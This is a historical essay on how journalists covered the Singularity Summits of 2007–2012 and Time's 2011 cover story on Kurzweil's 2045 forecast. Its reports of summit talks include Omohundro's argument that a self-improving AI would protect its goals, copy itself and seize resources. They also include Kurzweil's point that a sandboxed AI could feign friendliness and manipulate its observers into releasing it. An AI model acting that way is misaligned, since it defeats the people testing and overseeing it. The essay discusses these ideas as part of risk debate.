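Wohlsen wrote that Kurzweil was so confident of the singularity that he had set a year for it, but he gave the wrong year, 2029. Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045, the year The Christian Science Monitor had correctly printed in 2005. Long after Wohlsen's article, when the host of the radio programme Science Friday asked whether 2045 still stood, Kurzweil said "I'm sticking with that prediction", although he expected human-level AI within five years.

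The slip is easy to understand, because Wohlsen had just defined the singularity as the point where machines overtake their makers, and 2029 is close to Kurzweil's real forecast for that event. Kurzweil uses the word for something later and larger, the merger of people with their machines. Leaving out the sixteen years between the two dates makes him sound as if he believed in a sudden intelligence explosion. Wohlsen also called him "director of the Singularity Institute", which would have led most readers to think that Kurzweil ran it, though Emerson was its executive director.

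### Ronald Bailey on Friendly AI

The fullest account of the 2007 Summit appeared two days after it ended, in the libertarian magazine Reason. Bailey opened by asking whether a super-smart AI would keep humans as pets or turn the whole Earth, "including the messy organic bits like us", into computronium, matter rearranged to do computing. He also wrote there that the Institute's chief goal was to make sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. He gave separate dates for Kurzweil's two predictions, with AIs arriving before 2030 and the singularity before 2050.

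Bailey reported a factual objection from Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Norvig doubted that progress in general was accelerating, since the world economy had grown at a steady 1.6 percent a year over the past century and life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil, who joined by video link, answered that he was talking mainly about information technology, and that economic statistics miss improvements in quality. An Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, about $7,800 in 2007 money, while a far more capable iMac cost $1,149. Bailey thought this an excellent point. It is a fair answer on economic growth, but it does not address life expectancy.

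Bailey then asked how anyone would build such a machine. Most speakers had given up on specifying every detail in advance. Some hoped to copy the brain, and others wanted to raise an AI like a child. Ben Goertzel planned to release self-improving virtual babies and pets into online worlds such as Second Life, where people would play with them and teach them. Bailey asked what would stop one of these babies from escaping into the wider internet if it had a superhuman mind and the moral stability of a teenage boy. James Hughes, another speaker, cited the Storm worm as an early example of the danger. By his figures, this malicious program had infected more than 50 million computers, and it attacked anyone who tried to stop it.

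The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the most rigorous argument for danger. He reasoned that an AI able to improve itself would come to act like the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks, whatever its makers had built it to do. Such an agent tries to maximize its utility function, a measure of how well things are going by its own standards. Omohundro derived four drives from this. The agent will be efficient, because waste lowers its utility. It will protect itself, and above all its utility function, for instance by keeping spare copies and forming alliances for mutual defence. It will acquire resources, because they help it achieve nearly any goal. And it will be creative, looking for new ways to satisfy its goals.

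In Omohundro's argument, the third drive makes the machine compete with people for whatever they need, even if it hates nobody. Bailey saw this, and wrote that if Omohundro was right, there was good reason to doubt that a "relentless utility maximizer" would be friendly to a less efficient humanity. This explained the Institute's fear better than Wohlsen's account of an amoral machine that turns hostile. Bailey wrote much less about the remedy, which was to teach AIs the highest human values, such as love and compassion.

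Two other speakers showed why that would be hard. Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine the ancient Greeks instilling their values in an AI. Bailey wrote that such a machine would surely have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. J. Storrs Hall, who worked at an institute for nanotechnology, argued that a super-smart AI with access to its own source code could change any fixed rules, so designers should give it something like a conscience that can extend moral rules to new cases. Bailey reported both Hall's and Omohundro's views without remarking that they disagree. A machine that protects its utility function will keep whatever values it started with, even once it is clever enough to rewrite them. That makes the Greek example much more alarming, since nobody would get a second chance to set them.

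Hall also proposed that developers publish their AIs' source code. His reason came from Robin Hanson, who had remarked that people already live with superhuman psychopaths, namely corporations, and survive partly because outsiders can audit their books. Hughes suggested that only governments should own dangerous AIs, as with nuclear weapons. Bailey rejected this in Reason. He wrote that governments are superhuman psychopaths too, and that nobody could permanently prevent human psychopaths from building AIs in secret. He concluded that everyone should "hope for and support" the Institute's attempt to build a friendly AI first. This conclusion follows only if the first such AI can hold off all later ones, which is the assumption about small groups that Hanson had disputed in 2000.

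Bailey's report gives life extension one sentence. Peter Voss, the founder of an AI company, asked the audience to imagine AIs equivalent to 100,000 scientists with doctorates working on ageing around the clock. Voss also thought AIs were quite likely within five years and almost certain within ten, a forecast that had failed by 2017. Bailey used no religious imagery. He was a sympathetic reporter whose last book had defended biotechnology, but he came away more worried than dazzled, and he hoped the Institute's efforts would "keep the ride from getting too rough".

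### Where the jokes came from in 2007

The religious joke that September came from readers. On the technology discussion site Slashdot, runamock (2007), in *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit*, announced the event by quoting Good's argument for the intelligence explosion. The quotation ends at "the last invention that man need ever make", leaving out Good's condition that the machine be docile. Several commenters raised the concern themselves. One wanted to change "need ever make" to "is allowed to make", and another thought people would still have to invent a way of stopping the machines.

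An anonymous commenter raised a more serious objection. If designers become more intelligent but the best machine they can design improves by less than they do, each generation gains less than the last, until a machine can design only its equal. Yudkowsky's chain reaction would then die out. Another reader, posting as Goaway, jokingly told the objector to stop bringing logic and maths into the discussion, because "This is the Nerd Rapture, and heresy will not be tolerated!" Goaway was applauding the objection, not answering it, but the five hundred or so comments included far more argument than ridicule.

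OSNews, a site for computing enthusiasts, linked to a report by the technology news service CNET with a sober summary about the "benefits and risks" of AI. A reader there complained of "an unpleasant air of rapturism" because the singularity was always "either something wonderful or a doomsday scenario or both". The reader applied the religious comparison to fear as well as hope, much as Jaron Lanier had in 2000.

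An attendee wrote in IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* that the event felt "academic" and that the audience was civilised and serious. Hughes had helped to found IEET, so the account isn't neutral, but it agrees with Bailey's.

A week before the Summit, Yudkowsky appeared on Coast to Coast AM, a late-night American radio show known for the paranormal, which also covered psychic spies that night. He was sceptical of forecasts that powerful AI would arrive between 2020 and 2030, because nobody yet understood the mind well enough to build one. According to the programme's summary, Coast to Coast AM's *Artificial Intelligence & The Singularity* (2007), he also expected AIs to be "ethical" and to help humanity evolve. This is nearly the opposite of the doubt that had led him to Friendly AI. The summary's writer most likely mistook the aim of his research for a prediction.

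### San Jose, 2008

The third Summit had a broader programme, with hardly a talk about harm, and the coverage changed with it. Singh (2008), in *Captured by Robots!*, previewed it for the weekly Metro Silicon Valley. He called the singularity "either magical or apocalyptic or impossible depending on which camp you're in". The column's strongest warning was Vinge's prediction that the human era would end. Singh presented Kurzweil as "the rock star of the entire theory" and as a founder of the Summit, and did not mention the Singularity Institute. He joked that readers who did not want to upload their minds or "cheat death" could go to a tattoo convention one block down the street that weekend, and that their bodies would not feel the same after either event. But he also described the speakers as leaders in their fields.

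Sonia Arrison, a columnist for TechNewsWorld, acknowledged in the first sentence of *Technological Singularity: Utopia or Annihilation?* that people had called the idea "the rapture of the nerds", but added that "such derision" had not kept some 500 enthusiasts away. She credited Kurzweil with popularising the concept and, like Singh, quoted nobody from the Institute's staff.

The religious comparison in the body of her column came from a speaker, the economist James Miller. He told the crowd that he could not understand why a rational "singularist" would travel to the conference, since a fatal accident on the way would mean missing utopia. When somebody asked how this differed from Christian belief in the end times, he saw no real difference. He thought people who expect the singularity should stay off the roads for the same reason that "a Christian shouldn't commit adultery". His point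 was about incentives, that anyone who expects an enormous reward, whether heaven or a very long life, has a strong reason not to forfeit it. The comparison concerns how believers should behave, not whether they have good reasons for their beliefs.

Arrison gave more space to engineers who kept their distance from such talk. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, said he felt "like an accidental tourist" and described chips that might one day let doctors sequence genes in their offices. Dharmendra Modha of IBM told the audience that no computer could "even remotely mimic" the human mind, then estimated that an IBM supercomputer might simulate a human brain in real time by 2018. Danger appears only in her subtitle, a subheading and a closing line about a distant computer that could "either save or threaten humanity". By 2008, a sympathetic columnist could attend a Summit without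 picking up the Institute's argument.

Journalists also took part in the 2008 Summit. Modha wrote that the highlight of the day was the opening conversation between Vinge and Bob Pisani of the business channel CNBC. Glenn Zorpette, whose editorial in IEEE Spectrum had mocked the "rapture of the geeks" four months earlier, also appeared on the programme. The organisers invited the science writer John Horgan to debate Kurzweil. Kurzweil showed slides of accelerating technologies, and Horgan replied that medicine had made little or no headway against cancer and schizophrenia and that nobody knew how brains make minds.

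In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) remembered himself as the "token skeptic" at a "cult-y conclave" of true believers. He was writing seventeen years after the 2008 Summit and in a harsher mood, so his account is better evidence of his later views than of what the audience was like. One audience member predicted in *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008), published the day after the Summit, that within a few years managers would reject any long-term plan that lacked a section on the singularity.

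Kurzweil benefited from the Summit's wider range of speakers. When Google and NASA announced their plans for Singularity University, the NZ Herald described the new school as a group of futurists headed by Kurzweil, mentioned his forthcoming film, and cited distinguished speakers at "Stanford's 2008 Singularity Summit" as people who shared his ideas. But the Summit had left Stanford two years before, and the speakers cited included Horgan, who was a skeptic.

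## What did reporters write about the Summits of 2009 to 2012?

The 2009 Summit, the first in New York, began and ended with the Singularity Institute's own subject. Andy Ross collected the programme and condensed press reports on his website as *Singularity Summit 2009*, which lists Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute, as both the first speaker after the welcome and the last. Her first talk was "Shaping the intelligence explosion", and Yudkowsky spoke on "Cognitive biases and giant risks" just before her last. But the organisers had advertised other speakers in an announcement titled *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009*, which McCabe (2009) posted to a mailing list.

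Most reporters followed the advertising. They gave eternal life more space than reporters had before 2009, and several called Kurzweil a prophet, or the singularity a rapture, in their own words. Wohlsen and Arrison had left such language to others. Some reporters still covered the danger, and two explained it well in 2009.

### Goldfish, cranes and atomic bombs

Stuart Fox covered Salamon's opening talk in Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009). In Fox's account, she argued that just as a goldfish can't appreciate opera and a cat can't learn quantum mechanics, people will meet problems they can't understand. They will build machines to solve those problems, much as they build cranes to make up for weak muscles. If the machines' goals differ from human goals, people and machines will compete for resources, and "when you compete with something vastly smarter than yourself, you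 lose". Salamon thought that giving the machines the right goals would take more care than looking after nuclear weapons. Her argument was the one Omohundro had made in 2007, but without his economics.

Fox then reported a complication raised by Anders Sandberg, a philosopher at Oxford, who expected engineers to base the first AI on a human brain. The brain would have to be some particular person's, and that person's traits might then be locked into every later AI as the software spread. Fox remarked that the people who volunteer for scientific tests are mostly broke, half-stoned students, and he advised readers to keep letting their "robot overlord" win at beer pong. Readers have to follow Sandberg's reasoning to get the joke, because it depends on the first AI's traits lasting.

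Ronald Bailey again gave the fullest explanation. In the second paragraph of *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, in Reason, he wrote that the Institute existed to make sure super-smart AIs would be friendly to people. He reported Salamon's warning that such machines might get rid of humans simply because human matter is "not optimally arranged to achieve their goals". She also said nobody could control an intelligence explosion once it had started, and compared the attempt to putting a leash on an exploding atomic bomb.

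Bailey also described a dispute over whether anyone could test such a machine safely. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed growing AI inside a sealed computer simulation. By Ross's account, designers would select the cleverest programs, control everything that entered the simulation and keep the programs from learning about the people outside. Chalmers suggested that people could let the result out if it turned out to be nice. Kurzweil, whom most reporters treated as the Summit's great optimist, objected that nobody can find out whether it is nice without looking inside. He argued that a mind so much cleverer than its observers would notice them and manipulate them into releasing it, and that it could pretend to be friendly until then.

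His objection also applies to a joke by Glenn Derene of Popular Mechanics, who wrote that he would unplug a computer that began improving its own intelligence and take a baseball bat to it. Nobody would have a reason to do that if the machine seemed friendly.

The audience was less frightened than Salamon. Peter Thiel asked people to raise their hands for the scenario that worried them most, and Bailey estimated the shares by eye. About 30 percent chose terrorism with engineered germs, 25 percent a nuclear war that started between Israel and Iran, and 10 percent a totalitarian world state. Runaway global warming, tiny machines that eat all living matter, and robots that kill everyone got about 5 percent each. Another 30 percent were most afraid that the singularity would take too long. Bailey's figures add up to 110 percent, so either they are rough or some people voted twice.

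Thiel sided with those impatient for the singularity. He argued that without fast growth, Americans might have to save 40 percent of their incomes and retire at 80. He was the Institute's best-known donor, and he told its own conference that he feared a late singularity more than a bad one. Reporters who heard that talk had some excuse for leaving out the Institute's warning.

Others mentioned the danger without giving the argument for it. In Forbes, Myers quoted Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, who said that after the singularity humans would be "as powerless as jellyfish are in today's world". She did not report why he thought so or what his organisation proposed to do about it, so the remark sounds like a prophecy. She went straight on to a popular talk about robotic cars, and closed by saying that the speakers' vision was "a little horrifying at times" and that they promised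 to keep working "to guarantee our survival".

Olivia Koski wrote *The Singularity Summit Was Near; It Has Now Come and Gone* (2009) for Scienceline, a student-run science magazine in New York. She reported that people at the conference often referred casually to Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. She understood the singularity as the point at which people lose control and superintelligent machines take over, and wrote that "the hope" was for friendly ones. She attributed this whole view to Kurzweil, though he expects people to merge with the machines. She also noted that near the end a "friend" of the Institute asked the audience to give money for research on the singularity. She did not connect that research with making the machines friendly, so readers could easily have missed that this was its purpose.

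### Reporters begin to call Kurzweil a prophet

*Calling all transhumanists* (2009), a preview dated the day before the Summit, introduced the singularity with the sentence "It is to futurists what the Rapture is to fundamentalist Christians." The writer did not attribute the comparison to critics or wags. The preview shares whole sentences with Myers's article in Forbes, so she probably wrote both. The Forbes article appeared ten days later without the Rapture sentence, but in it Myers wrote that there was "no shortage of prophets predicting the end is near". She also wrote of "cargo-cult enthusiasm", after the Pacific islanders who were said to build imitation airstrips in the hope that planes full of goods would return.

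The preview reported that Vassar put the chance of a singularity at just under 25 percent by 2040 and 70 percent by 2060, provided that no nuclear war or general collapse came first. Myers left these odds out of the later article. They fit poorly with her image of a prophet, since Vassar thought a singularity by 2040 was unlikely. Her sceptic was Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had not attended. He said that human-level AI was "really hard" and that none of his colleagues had ever mentioned the singularity. His remarks were fair evidence of computer scientists' attitudes in 2009, but they did not address the Institute's claim that computer scientists ought to be thinking about the singularity.

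Other reporters used the same religious vocabulary. In Ross's condensed versions, Fox described Kurzweil as the singularity's first prophet, who came to strengthen the faithful, and Derene asked readers to imagine a technological rapture in which they upload their minds and become immortal. Weird Things' *the singularity’s mysterious allure* (2009) quoted Derene's introduction, where Derene wrote that a "kooky-sounding technology theory" deserved a hearing because clever people and venture capitalists were discussing it. The blogger pointed out that investors' interest proves nothing about an idea, and noted that Derene had acknowledged this.

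Two student journalists vividly described the believers in *Fear the Singularity* (Yale Daily News, 2009). They wrote that when Kurzweil appeared, the audience fell silent and people "choked on their samosas and carrot sticks". They called him "the father of the Singularity" and wrote of "ludicrous claims and messianic elements", but they also thought the idea rested on "a rigorous understanding of the organizational principles of the universe". They got some details wrong themselves, dating the singularity to 2029, as Wohlsen had done, and taking Moore's law to mean a doubling every ten years. They also called the first super-intelligent machine "the last human invention of all time" but left out Good's condition that it be docile. Despite the headline, they gave readers no reason to fear the singularity beyond a farewell to "Mother Earth".

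The most considered religious reading came from a critic of transhumanism who blogged live from the hall on both days for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal of technology and ethics. He described Kurzweil's first appearance as "the king descending after the play to render his judgment before the people". He wrote that the master of ceremonies had introduced Kurzweil as the reason everyone was there, and that Kurzweil then rambled and ran twenty minutes over in a conference that otherwise kept strictly to time. In his retrospective he called Kurzweil the movement's "*de facto* spiritual leader (and head coach)".

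He complained that most talks were too dry and technical, and that hardly any speakers made the grand statements he was waiting for about the movement's moral purpose. Talks like these are weak evidence that the movement was a religion. He explained the gap by separating the movement's means, which he thought were scientific, from its ends, which he thought were "rather like those of a spiritual movement". He saw the spiritual side in the audience, where people huddled around the famous speakers and asked one another whether they had seen Ray. But people also behave like that at film festivals, and he himself used the words "celebrity worship".

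A reader commented below The New Atlantis's report on the first day that these people talked about the singularity exactly as some Christians talk about the Rapture. The blogger agreed and cited MacLeod's phrase, but added that the two were "not exactly alike", because transhumanists want to bring the event about "by their own hands, not by God's". Singularitarians usually defend themselves the same way. He also mentioned that an audience member had put the comparison to Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit. Yet he treated the Institute's warning as a joke. When a moderator asked on the second day whether scientists should drop everything else and work on AI, the blogger added, in mocking capitals, what was presumably the reason: "Our Very Existence Depends Upon It".

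### More room for eternal life

In his 2007 report, Bailey gave life extension one sentence. In 2009 he spent four consecutive paragraphs on copying minds into computers and another on defeating old age. He was writing for the same magazine, but the programme had changed, with two talks on copying whole brains straight after Salamon's opening.

Sandberg told the audience that engineers might emulate a human brain in about twenty years, though he did not know whether the copy would have a mind. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist, argued that longer life was not enough, because a body can still die in an accident. He wanted to free the mind from "its single fragile substrate". Because the simplest method would slice up the brain to scan it, he suggested that tiny machines might replace the brain bit by bit instead. Chalmers thought that an upload would be the same person if it kept the same functional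 organisation. He also speculated that a superintelligent AI might rebuild the dead from articles, videos and restaurant receipts. Bailey connected uploads to safety by presenting them as one way to get AIs that are friendly to people, but a reader could still finish the article thinking that the Institute's purpose was immortality.

Aubrey de Grey's talk on the point at which medicine outpaces ageing also drew coverage. Fight Aging!'s *Coverage of This Year's Singularity Summit* (2009) excerpted a report of his calculation that the hardest part is pushing average lifespans past the present maximum of about 120 years. After that, by his reckoning, medicine can advance more slowly and still outpace ageing, so the first thousand-year-old will probably be only about twenty years older than the first person to reach 150. Fight Aging!'s writer, who campaigns for longer lives, explained that such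 talks belonged at an AI conference because the two causes shared funders, such as Thiel's foundation, and workers, since de Grey had once tried to build commercial AI. The writer was pleased with the amount of coverage, but not with its "usual level of fact-mangling".

Reporters also routinely mentioned Kurzweil's diet. The Yale students wrote that he was "61 but plans to live forever" and drank ten cups of green tea and twenty glasses of water a day. He planned to have his body frozen if he died too soon.

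The science journalist Carl Zimmer examined these promises at length in an article for Playboy, which Scientific American republished in December 2010 as *Can You Live Forever?* He opened with a person whose mind moves into a computer step by step while a nurse throws the brain away as medical waste. He wrote that the singularity, "with all its promises of a technorapture", seemed designed to bring out the worst in sceptics like him, and he quoted Horgan's charge that it was "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". Zimmer then checked the promises, which almost nobody else covering the Summits did.

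Kurzweil had predicted progress in computers well but progress in medicine badly. In 1990 he predicted that a machine would be world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. In 1999 he predicted that new treatments would greatly reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease within ten years, yet heart disease killed 829,072 Americans in 2006. Zimmer argued that understanding does not grow in step with the power of technology. By October 2009 American researchers had read the complete genomes of 4,087 flu viruses, and the number was rising almost exponentially. But swine flu was spreading through New York that month, and people could only wash their hands and wait for a vaccine. This is a better objection to Kurzweil's graphs than any joke about the Rapture, because it explains how a curve can be accurate and the prediction based on it can still be wrong.

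He also checked Kurzweil's advice on staying alive until the singularity. Kurzweil recommended 500 milligrams of vitamin C a day and cited a small study of cells in laboratory dishes. Harvard researchers had followed 7,627 women, half of whom took that dose, for about a decade and found no overall benefit in preventing cancer.

Zimmer then asked scientists who study the brain. Olaf Sporns of Indiana University, who had mapped the connections between a thousand regions of the brain, said that uploading a person's mind "is not going to happen". He did expect machines with mental processes like those of humans, saying "That is going to happen". Gary Marcus, a psychologist who spoke at the Summit, scoffed at another speaker's claim that humanlike AI was ten years away. But he worried that people might some day build a machine clever enough to expand its own intelligence without help, and Zimmer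 ended by agreeing that people should start to prepare.

So Zimmer reached something close to the Institute's conclusion through the sceptics. He quoted neither Salamon nor Yudkowsky and, like Wohlsen, described the Institute only as an organisation with Kurzweil as its "director". He told readers that sensible people worried about self-improving machines, but didn't mention that the conference's organisers had voiced the same worry for years.

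### The New York Times at Singularity University

The most prominent article of 2010 was a report by Ashlee Vance that filled two full pages of The New York Times business section in June. It focused on Singularity University, as Bailey noted in Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream*, rather than on a Summit. Students there paid $25,000 for a ten-week course. Peter Diamandis, who created the X Prize and founded the school with Kurzweil, told them that he intended to live for 700 years. When they chuckled, he replied, "I say this seriously". Another lecturer expected people to grow tables and chairs as plants.

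Vance called Kurzweil the singularity's most ubiquitous spokesman and reported his plans to live for hundreds of years and to bring back the dead, including his father. MindBlog's *The Singularity* (2010) quoted three critics from Vance's article. James Hughes said that many people thought Kurzweil had "hijacked the Singularity term". The physicist Jonathan Huebner had divided the number of innovations by the world's population and concluded that the rate peaked in 1873. The British journalist Andrew Orlowski described the singularity as "rich people building a lifeboat and getting off the ship".

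None of these objections was about dangerous machines. Hughes came closest, since the hijacked meaning was the one the Institute needed. One reader searched the article for the names of the Institute and Yudkowsky and found neither. Bailey thought Vance "fairly respectful", while Horgan complained in *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American, that the paper took the idea seriously just because clever people believed in it.

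The religious comparison followed on the day of publication. In Silicon Valley Watcher's *Is "The Singularity" The Elite Geeks' Version Of "The Rapture"?*, a blogger quoted Orlowski's line about a lifeboat and introduced it with "As in the Christian Rapture, only a few will get there". Orlowski had made a point about money, which the blogger turned into one about a chosen few. He then joked that he would choose Kurzweil's rapture over the Christian one because it would arrive sooner. He could make this comparison only because he had learned from Vance's report that the singularity meant a select few living for ever, and it makes no sense applied to an intelligence explosion, which has no chosen few.

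### "A bit Californian"

At a reception in Thiel's San Francisco apartment during the 2010 Summit, Vassar told a reporter for The Independent, a British newspaper, that there were two possible futures. In one, robots would kill the reporter and everybody the reporter loved, and in the other, "you are going to live forever". He said clever people could make a strong case for each outcome, so everyone had an interest in paying attention. The reporter thought he spoke with both mischief and "clear-eyed sincerity".

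The line fairly summarizes the Institute's view that superintelligence would turn out extremely well or extremely badly. But it omits the Institute's reason for existing, the idea that research done beforehand might affect the outcome. Without that idea, the line already sounds religious, with damnation and eternal life as the only outcomes. Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010*, a short notice linking to the article, repeated the quotation directly under its headline and called Vassar an "A.I. guru".

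In its headline for *Revenge of the nerds*, The Independent asked whether futurists were leading the world towards "nerdocalypse", a word that Wohlsen had attributed to wags three years before. The article included short profiles of futurists, among them Stewart Brand, a veteran of the 1960s counterculture and the environmental movement. Brand had long been an enthusiast for technology and recommended that people consider engineering the climate. Yet he said that the singularity "has correctly been characterised as the Rapture of the Nerds", though the profile did not give his reasons.

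Demis Hassabis, then a 34-year-old neuroscientist in London, was interested in the singularity but was not a Singularitarian. "Maybe it's because of my British side," he said, "but it's a bit Californian, I think." He thought researchers were so far from "anything being dangerous or sentient" that they needed to do much more work before they could properly analyse the dangers. But he said the danger was potentially "the ultimate thing we might have to deal with" if AI research succeeded. He disagreed with the Institute about the order of the work, and wanted to build first and analyse the risk once there was something to analyse. That is sensible if progress comes gradually. If Yudkowsky's chain reaction is possible, there could be too little time between the first system worth analysing and the first one beyond control.

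Ben Goertzel gave The Independent's reporter the clearest account of why people disagreed. He contrasted Kurzweil's "kinder, gentler singularity", in which life goes on much as it does now but without disease or scarcity, with Vinge's view that "all bets are off" once there is a being ten times as smart as people. Goertzel leaned towards Vinge and said that Kurzweil and others played down the uncertainty of making things "massively more capable than us". Few American articles had distinguished so plainly between a comforting singularity and a frightening one.

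The paper's account of the remedy was weaker. The remedy it reported came from David Hanson, a roboticist who made artificial faces. He argued that people would pick fights with machines they feared, and that this would grow more dangerous as the machines grew smarter, so he built robots that people could love. Salamon's argument doesn't depend on fights or fear, because a machine might take what people need while everyone is still fond of it. The reporter named the Institute and its president but didn't explain the Institute's research on Friendly AI.

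Immortality was a recurring theme in the rest of the article. Goertzel had arranged for a company to freeze his body so that later scientists could revive him, and he predicted that artificial biologists would "abolish involuntary death". Max More, a philosopher, was "hoping not to age and die", but he too refused to be called a Singularitarian because the idea relied on a single method of forecasting.

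### A sceptic on the programme

In February 2011 Time put Kurzweil's year 2045 on its cover, and by the October Summit reporters could assume that readers had heard of it. *The future cometh* (2011), a long report on PhysOrg, treated the conference respectfully, as part of the acceleration of technology since the first spears and boomerangs. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, took the opposite view in Scientific American. He had spoken at the Summit himself, as by 2011 the organisers were used to inviting people who disagreed with them.

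Shermer's *In the Year 9595*, in Scientific American, described the date predicted for the Singularity as the year when computers would exceed all human intelligence a billion times over and "humans will realize immortality". Asked for his position on immortality, Shermer answered "I'm for it!" But he wrote that he became suspicious whenever a "soothsayer" expected the biggest event in history to fall "in the prophet's own lifetime". He based this suspicion on the Copernican principle, the assumption that one's own place and time are not special. For once, he wanted to hear a futurist or "religious diviner" predict something for the year 7510.

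The principle is a good reason to ask for strong evidence, but it can't settle the matter alone. Some generations do live through large events, and someone who applied the principle in 1940 would have dismissed the atomic bomb.

Shermer also argued that AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence, because neuroscientists had the complete wiring diagram of a tiny roundworm and still did not understand how it "thinks". He assumed that engineers must understand a brain before they can build something as capable. That assumption turned out to be wrong, and his estimate now looks far too long. He also described having to give his talk early because another speaker's swarm of little robots would not work. Either a wireless microphone or the hall's wireless network was interfering with their signals, and nobody could work out how to fix it.

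Shermer wrote almost nothing about the dangers of AI. His one reference to them was a complaint about "highfalutin braggadocio of how close we are to computers taking over the world", so he took the Institute's warning as a boast. Yudkowsky had spoken at the same Summit on the unsolved problems of Friendly AI.

### The last Summit

Hamdan Azhar, a data scientist, wrote about the 2012 Summit for the website Mic. The headline of his article, *Human Immortality*, promised a day when humans would live for ever, and the article began with unattributed quotations from the hall. One speaker said that people die only because they are "not currently smart enough not to die", and another said that solving Friendly AI was the key to saving the world. Azhar summed up the speakers' vision as an "inevitable future" without death, poverty or violence.

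Further down, Azhar reported that Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, thought it unlikely that advanced AI would serve human goals. Muehlhauser said the Institute aimed to make a good singularity more likely by developing new mathematics. Azhar had conflated the Kurzweil school's view that a happy future is inevitable with the Institute's incompatible view that it is improbable, as the programme had encouraged people to do since 2006.

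Azhar's best material was about Kurzweil's audience. After the keynote a man stood up, said that he was in his sixties like Kurzweil, and asked in a faltering voice, "Do you think we'll make it?" Azhar took a few seconds to realise that the man meant immortality. Kurzweil replied that in 25 years medicine would add a year of life for every year that passed, and that they had "a very good chance of making it through". The exchange is the strongest evidence in all this coverage that some people came to the Summits for consolation.

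Kurzweil described a future of ever-improving health, wealth and happiness, and Azhar asked him how anyone could know this if the singularity is a break after which nobody can know what happens. At the party that evening, Kurzweil grinned and said that they would keep improving. Yudkowsky had made the same objection in 2007, arguing that the strong claims of the three schools contradict each other. Azhar suspected that people project their deepest hopes onto anything unknowable. He found some support in Vinge, who told him that the singularity was like an avalanche and might be "a mellow experience", and that he only wanted people to think about the consequences.

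The Verge, a technology news site, published the best-known report under the title "Rapture of the nerds", which Doctorow and Stross had just given their novel. It seems to be the article whose opening Lifeboat News reposted. The reporter began with Julia Galef, the president of the Center for Applied Rationality, a group close to the Institute, who stood on stage in front of a huge picture of the dying android from the film *Blade Runner*. Galef said that the android still feels his life has meaning although he knows how it will end, and that "for lack of a better word, he has a soul". She thought people were in the same position, since they had learned from science that they were machines for copying DNA. The reporter remarked that although the audience's careers depended on data, the talk kept drifting towards "the larger, unanswerable questions of life".

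Later in the article the reporter quoted a first-time attendee who called Kurzweil's entrance "definitely a Jesus moment", and warned that "making a religion of rationality" could lead very smart people to "insane-sounding ideas". The reporter noticed the fear that Azhar's headline had left out, but treated it as an emotion that the Institute "leveraged" to raise money and win support. Koski had seen a similar appeal in 2009. An appeal to fear is manipulative only if the danger is imaginary, so the reporter's verdict depended on whether machines really were dangerous, which the reporter could not learn from a weekend among the audience.

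The Institute's sympathisers went through the article line by line in an online discussion. One thought a report without factual errors was remarkable by the standards of the press. Another replied that several quotations were invented or misattributed, but gave no examples there. A third objected that a single remark by a newcomer had linked rationality to religion in readers' minds. The reporter had denied coming away with the idea that the Institute was "some kind of apocalyptic cult", and one member wondered how many readers would still remember the word "didn't" in that sentence a week later.

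## What did Time's 2011 cover story on 2045 say?

Six months after the 2010 Summit, Time (2011) put the singularity on the cover of its 21 February issue, under the line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Lev Grossman, who covered technology for the magazine, wrote the story, and it appeared online on 10 February. According to Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?*, the American, European, Asian and South Pacific editions all carried the same cover line.

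Grossman wrote about 4,800 words, centred on Ray Kurzweil. He opened with a 1965 appearance on the game show *I've Got a Secret*, in which the 17-year-old Kurzweil played a short piano piece. His secret was that he had built the computer that composed it. Grossman returned to game shows near the end, because IBM's Watson was about to compete on *Jeopardy!*. In between, he explained Kurzweil's forecasts, described the Summit and the search for a cure for ageing, and set out the sceptics' doubts with Kurzweil's replies.

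### How Kurzweil reached 2045

Kurzweil began measuring the pace of technology around 1980 because an invention can fail if it arrives too early, and he wanted to time his own. He plotted how much computing power $1,000 would buy each year and found that it doubled every couple of years. The curve stayed smooth when he extended it back to 1900, through the vacuum tubes and relays that preceded transistors. He found similar curves for the cost of sequencing DNA and the number of internet hosts, and he called the pattern the law of accelerating returns.

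Grossman's last example was Kurzweil's frequent claim that an ordinary mobile phone cost a millionth as much as the computer he had used at MIT forty years earlier and was a thousand times as powerful. By that comparison, a dollar bought a billion times as much computing, which is about thirty doublings in forty years, or one every sixteen months. If computing power had doubled every two years, as Kurzweil's graph suggested, the gain would have been only about a millionfold. The two figures could be consistent if the doubling time shortened over those forty years. Grossman may have meant this when he wrote that computers were getting "faster faster", but the phrase also fits a fixed doubling time.

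The 2045 date requires much faster growth. Kurzweil estimated that the artificial intelligence created that year would be about a billion times the sum of all human intelligence in 2011, but he expected computers to reach human level only at the end of the 2020s. Even on the generous assumption that all the machines of 2030 together equalled all human minds, they would need thirty doublings in fifteen years, or one every six months. Extra spending on computers could supply some of that growth, but Grossman mentioned only "vast increases in computing power" and falling costs.

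Kurzweil also chose the threshold of a billion times human intelligence. Grossman wrote that exponential curves "rocket skyward toward infinity", but an exponential curve never reaches infinity, and its shape doesn't single out any year. If Kurzweil had chosen a million instead, he would have needed ten fewer doublings, and at one every six months his date for the singularity would have been 2040.

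Grossman then added the other two schools of thought that Yudkowsky had tried to keep separate. He wrote that intelligent computers would take over their own development from slower human designers, which is Good's intelligence explosion. He also wrote that nobody could predict such machines without being as smart as they are, which is the argument for Vinge's event horizon. He noted that many Singularitarians were not "Kurzweilians" but did not explain what the others believed, which surprised a reader in the LessWrong discussion *Time Magazine has an article about the Singularity*.

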